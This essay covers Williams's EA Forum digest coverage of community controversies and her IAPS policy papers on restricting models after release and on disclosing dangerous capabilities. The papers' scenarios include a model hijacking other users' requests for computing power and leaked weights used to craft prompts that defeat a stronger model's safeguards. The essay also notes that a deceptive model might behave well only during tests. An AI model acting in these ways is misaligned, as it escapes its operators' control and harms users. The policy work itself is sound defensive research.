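The argument over Wytham Abbey was about how the movement spent its money. In April 2022 the charity that housed CEA bought the abbey, a manor house near Oxford dating from 1480, as a conference venue. Many people on the forum first heard about the purchase that December from a critic's tweet. The person who posted *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey* was shocked and angry, and noted that the estate had apparently been on sale for £15 million the year before.

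Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had raised the money, replied that it came from a grant for this purpose and not from FTX. He also explained that the abbey had little to do with CEA as most people understood it. "CEA" had been the name of both the organisation that ran conferences and the legal charity that housed it and other projects. The charity had since renamed itself the Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF) to avoid this confusion.

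In January, Williams summarised a later post by a forum user called nikos, who argued that the abbey's buyers should have announced the purchase and explained their reasons. She reported the main point well, which was that the movement depends on trust, so a purchase that looks bad can harm it. But she wrote that "CEA (now EVF)" had bought the abbey. This was correct for the legal charity, but it could easily have made a newcomer think that CEA itself had changed its name. She also left out the price and the source of the money, both of which mattered to anyone deciding whether the purchase was extravagant.

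The disputes led Chris Leong to ask in January whether posts about them belonged on the forum's front page, and Williams summarised the discussion in the comments. People suggested a separate tab for community issues or a tag that readers could filter out, and discussed how to do this without suppressing debate. Three weeks later she covered an analysis by Lizka and Ben West, two of the forum's staff. All ten of the highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. Lizka and West thought community posts scored so highly because everyone can understand them and has an opinion about them.

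The staff then began a test that moved community posts to their own section, lower on the front page. The reason for their concern was clear in Williams's next issue, where 13 of the 31 entries in the main section were under "Community & Media" and only four were about AI. She chose posts by karma, which tended to be higher for community arguments, so her selection favored them too. She put them near the end, where they were easier to skip, but they still took up much of the issue.

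### Reports of sexual harassment

Williams had covered complaints about the treatment of women before they reached the press. In early December she summarised a post by Maya D, a 22-year-old who described her disappointment with the movement. She included some of the post's examples, such as a list ranking women in the Bay Area, and reported CEA's explanation that it often couldn't discuss its actions because the people who came to it wanted confidentiality.

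Williams covered the February *TIME* magazine investigation in much less detail. The post *EA Sexual Harassment and Abuse* linked to and quoted the article. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan told the magazine that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in one year to get her to join a polyamorous group, and that they shamed or pressured her when she said no. Williams wrote only that the article contained allegations of several incidents of harassment and abuse.

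Williams gave more space to the response from Julia Wise of CEA's community health team. Wise said CEA had acted on some cases years earlier, had offered help in others but received no answer, and hadn't known about the rest. This was useful, especially since Williams also told readers how to contact the team. But readers learned more about how CEA had handled the complaints than about what the women said had happened to them.

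The next issue covered several posts prompted by the article. One described plans to study the experiences of women and minorities in the movement. Another argued that the movement's tolerance for odd behaviour made misconduct more likely, and a third suggested that polyamorous people should avoid dating anyone they might work with.

Later that month Cotton-Barratt identified himself as the unnamed "influential figure" in one of the cases. Williams reported that he had apologised and resigned from EVF's British board. She also wrote that someone had reported his behaviour to Wise in 2021, and that Wise had told the board only after the article came out. The board, she added, was hiring a law firm to investigate him and the community health team. Her account was much fuller this time, though she still didn't describe what he had done.

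### Whether a title is enough

There were good reasons to list some of these posts without summarising them. In mid-November 2022 the facts about FTX were changing daily, and a careful summary could have been wrong by the time people read it. A careless sentence might also have caused legal trouble for Williams and for RP, which supported the digest. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel had written two posts about the possible legal consequences for people connected to FTX, including the chance that their documents would become public.

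Fairness was another reason. Her summaries sometimes left out important details, as with Paul Christiano's estimates of AI risk. A similar omission in a summary of an accusation against a named person could do real harm.

But listing a post by title alone can be unfair too. One title in the first November list referred to MacAskill's role in putting Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk about a possible Twitter deal. It suggested that MacAskill had done something questionable, and without a summary, readers couldn't judge whether he had. Listing only the title also works badly when the accused party's reply gets a summary the following week, as the Future of Life Institute's did.

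Williams handled a complaint about a $500,000 grant better in early February. Open Philanthropy had given the money to an organisation called Helena for work on health security policy, and a forum user claimed that Helena had no apparent expertise in the subject. Williams summarised both the claim and the reply from the person who had investigated the grant. After checking references, he had thought it a reasonable bet, even though it might well fail. Her summary took two short paragraphs, and she could have covered the allegation against the Future of Life Institute in the same way.

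## Her AI governance research

Williams joined RP's AI governance team in May 2023. By September the team was publishing as IAPS, where she kept the title of research manager. Peter Wildeford also co-founded IAPS, according to IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. It is unclear exactly when IAPS became independent of RP, but her policy papers appeared under the institute's name, so IAPS should get the credit for them.

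Williams later led IAPS's Frontier Security team, which studied what the most capable AI models could do and how policy should respond. For a time she was also acting co-director. She described her main interests then as testing AI models, planning responses to risks, and international governance. In the second half of 2025, Jenny Marron, formerly of the White House National Security Council, became executive director, and Williams became managing director, in charge of daily operations. She now oversees three research teams. Her policy papers and the proposals in them are joint work with colleagues.

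### Restricting a model after its release

In 2023 most public work on preventing AI catastrophes was about testing models before release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) asked what a company should do if the tests miss something, or if a model becomes more dangerous once people are using it. They based their answer on cybersecurity, where companies plan for break-ins they fail to prevent.

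Tests miss some dangers partly because the methods are new and people use general-purpose models in so many ways. Other dangers arise only outside the laboratory, when a model interacts with other systems or with people determined to misuse it. A deceptive model might also behave well only during tests.

A model can also gain abilities after release, when users connect it to other software, find better ways to prompt it, or build agents (programs that let a model work through a long task by itself). These improvements can take days, while a new model takes months to build. The company's original tests can't cover tools that didn't exist at the time.

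O'Brien and colleagues sorted the possible responses into five kinds:

- Restrictions on users: the company blocks particular people or groups, or limits access to an approved list.
- Limits on frequency: it caps how many prompts people can send, or how many applications can run on the model.
- Limits on abilities or features: it filters out dangerous answers, shortens the model's working memory, or stops customers from retraining it.
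- Restrictions on use: it bans the model from high-stakes work or cuts it off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown: it withdraws the model, and in the worst case destroys it.

Companies can combine these options. For example, an outside auditor might keep the right to retrain a model after everyone else has lost that right. The range of options matters because a company with only an off switch will hesitate to use it.

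The plan for using them has four stages. In preparation, the company works out what could go wrong, decides what would trigger a response and who may act, and arranges backups with customers who need uninterrupted service. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down, as the company's plan allows.

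During monitoring, the company looks for problems in its own tests, users' prompts and complaints, and the news. Staff would learn to ignore alerts if too many were false alarms, so O'Brien and colleagues wanted graded alerts, with a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown.

Execution means containing the harm and then fixing its cause. If someone is using the model to design a dangerous virus, closing their account may contain the harm. Once the design is circulating, the company can no longer contain that incident, but it can still prevent the next one. In the follow-up stage, the company investigates, compensates customers and decides whether the model can return. The authors wanted a very high bar for bringing back a model that had proved capable of catastrophe. They also advised companies to write exceptions into their service contracts, because a promise of constant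 availability could push them to restore a model too early.

### The loosened limit

One scenario in the paper shows how a small commercial decision could make a safe product dangerous. People have used "Model A" without trouble for a long time. After user feedback, the company greatly raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agents built on the model used to stop working a few minutes into every hour, but now they can run continuously, and startups begin selling them to ordinary customers.

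Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. Nobody knows who is directing another network of agents that is stealing trade secrets about American computer chips through hacking and targeted fake emails.

The company's security team learns of this from the press. Its manager goes to the head of information security, and they find they already have a plan for users extending a model's abilities in dangerous ways. They bring back the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as energy and the emergency services. They also inform customers, government agencies and other AI companies. Over several months, the company identifies the culprits and adds more tracking, then lifts the limit again.

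The example is a good argument for mild, reversible measures. The model hadn't changed, so restoring the limit removed what had made the agents useful to the attackers, and most customers kept some access. But the company responded only after the damage was done, and it couldn't recover the stolen secrets. It would have done better to reassess the model before raising the limit. O'Brien and colleagues warned that releasing updates without new checks is risky, though they didn't draw that lesson from this case.

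### Objections to the plan

Withdrawing a model costs money. It can break customers' products, drive those customers to competitors and lead to lawsuits. O'Brien and colleagues suggested offering an older model in the meantime, paying compensation, and stating in contracts that the company may restrict access. They pointed out that Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. But few businesses relied on either by then, and the authors expected companies to be more reluctant to withdraw a model once it was part of many other products.

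Competition makes this harder, because a cautious company bears the cost of a withdrawal while its rivals gain the customers. The authors also worried that competition could lead companies to play down risks, release models too early and count on fixing them later. They hoped that companies would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that governments might add incentives or penalties. They also mentioned the mutual insurance clubs that shipowners use to share large losses. These were only suggestions, and the paper's open questions include how to remove the incentive to keep a dangerous model running.

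The plan depends on the company controlling access to its model. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or someone steals them, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the company can't call it back. The authors therefore excluded models with downloadable weights from the plan. They urged companies to look for other ways to give researchers access, and left preventing theft to security experts.

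They gave a partial answer in an appendix on cloud companies, which draws on unpublished work by the researcher Lennart Heim. Most large-scale use of AI runs on these companies' computers, whoever made the model, so the companies could help trace a harmful system and switch it off. This would do little about people running a model on their own machines.

Another of the paper's scenarios shows that keeping weights private isn't complete protection either. The weights of one company's model leak, and people use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the safeguards on another company's stronger model. The second company withdraws its model even from trusted customers, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

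### A real suspension

A US government order tested some of these ideas in June 2026. Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Three days later the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using the models. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not give details of the security concern.

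Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI developers to consider whether they needed nationality checks. The government later relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

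The government had asked for a restriction on certain users, but the result was a full withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues had noted that a company may struggle to tell which group a user belongs to, especially when people reach the model through another firm's product. That difficulty matters in a case like this, because a company that can't identify its users can't exclude only some of them. A narrower fix was also hard without knowing what the government was worried about.

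Other parts of the plan worked better. Anthropic withdrew the models quickly, and its older ones stayed available as a fallback. But Fable had been out for only three days, as long as Galactica, and the government had left Anthropic little choice. So the suspension is weak evidence about whether a company would voluntarily withdraw a model that thousands of businesses had relied on for a year.

Later in 2026 OpenAI did voluntarily delay a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision was easier in one respect, because no customer depended on the model yet.

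### Warning the government early

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model may need help from people who can protect power grids or hospitals. In June 2024, Williams and several IAPS colleagues proposed a system for getting that help, which they called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability is one that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also help defenders. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in software can be used to attack systems or to repair them.

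Williams and her co-authors interviewed 66 experts from government, companies, universities and research groups, and revised the design as they went. They took the basic idea from cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw in a program often report it privately so its maker can fix it before criminals hear about it.

In their system, a report starts with a finder, who might be a company employee, a hired tester, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The finder sends it to a coordinator, preferably a government office, which judges how serious it is and who needs to know. The coordinator then passes it to defenders, which could be government agencies, AI companies, or specialists such as the firms that make DNA to order.

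The paper describes a hypothetical company that discovers, partway through training, that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The coordinator sends the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council. The company tightens its security, and government agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

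In this scenario, an early warning helps defenders only if attackers haven't yet heard of the ability or can't get a model that has it. The scenario also assumes that the owners of old and badly maintained systems can repair them within a year, which may be the hardest part.

The report described several gaps the system was meant to fill. Tests for dangerous abilities were unreliable, and many of the experts thought the definitions were too vague. Companies feared that the government would leak their secrets, and independent researchers didn't know where to send a report. Even checking a result could be illegal if it meant, for example, getting a model to reveal classified nuclear information. Within the government, no office had the job of passing reports on, and it was unclear which agency would deal with a model that deceived people or acted on its own.

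Williams's colleagues Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee turned the report into a shorter memo for Congress, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, without her. The memo recommended housing the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, because it already received some reports on AI models. The original report had compared several possible homes without choosing one. According to the version on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the office would need about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies.

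The memo argued that the models of the time didn't give attackers much help. It called for a small "fire alarm" that the government could expand if that changed. It also answered the complaint that reporting would burden business by pointing out that the duty would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which meant a few large companies.

The existing reports to the bureau depended on President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which the memo warned the next administration might overturn. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The report recommended that Congress fund the US AI Safety Institute so that more agencies could take part in testing. The institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

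In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order is voluntary and doesn't let the government block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished the testing rules in August but didn't publish them (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Early access for the government covers part of what Williams and her colleagues wanted, but they also wanted a clear place for anyone to send a report. Independent researchers also can't follow the testing rules, because nobody outside the government and the companies has seen them.

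### How the labs reported weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026 a case closely resembling the hypothetical one arose at both Anthropic and OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

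The reports went to the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Google also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. The discussions began in the summer and were kept secret for months. In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer forms of encryption, which the weaknesses don't affect, and issued instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

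In the 2024 proposal's terms, the companies were the finders, and the NSA was both coordinator and defender. Defenders heard first, and the public warning included ways for people to protect themselves but no explanation of the attack. The main difference is that the companies and the government worked this out in private, whereas Williams and her colleagues had wanted Congress to set up the channel in law, with reporting duties, legal protection for people who came forward, and a named agency for each type of threat.

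VandeHei reported that the administration also asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results, and that it was unclear whether all the companies did. The 2024 report listed a pause among the steps a developer could take, but it didn't set out what should happen if the government wanted one and a company disagreed.

None of this is evidence that the companies were following the proposal. Cryptographers and security researchers had long reported flaws privately, and Williams and her colleagues took their idea from that practice. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI called looking for weaknesses early "best practice in cryptography".

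Anthropic had published some less urgent discoveries a few months earlier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic said neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk. Under the 2024 proposal, an outside office would have helped make such judgements.

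Government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In Williams and her colleagues' other worked example, an improved biological design tool made it easier to create dangerous pathogens. The cryptography reports went to an agency with decades of experience in codes and secrecy, but a company with an alarming result in biology would have a less obvious place to report it.

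### Other IAPS work and its uptake

In its review of 2025, IAPS counted eight major reports. One was a field guide to governing AI agents, the kind of system that causes the trouble in the loosened-limit scenario. Others covered protecting data centres, smuggling AI chips into China, and giving cyber defenders earlier or better access to AI tools than attackers have. The review credits these to the institute and doesn't name individual authors. By then Williams's job was at least as much running research as writing it.

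The institute's clearest policy successes concerned chips. IAPS reported that two bills in Congress had drawn on its research, one on checking where AI chips are located and one on rewarding people who report smuggling. It also said that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations on chip location. It listed no similar result for deployment corrections or coordinated disclosure. The easiest influence to trace is within IAPS itself, where the 2024 report recommended the restrictions from *Deployment corrections* as one way for a company to respond when it learns its model is dangerous.
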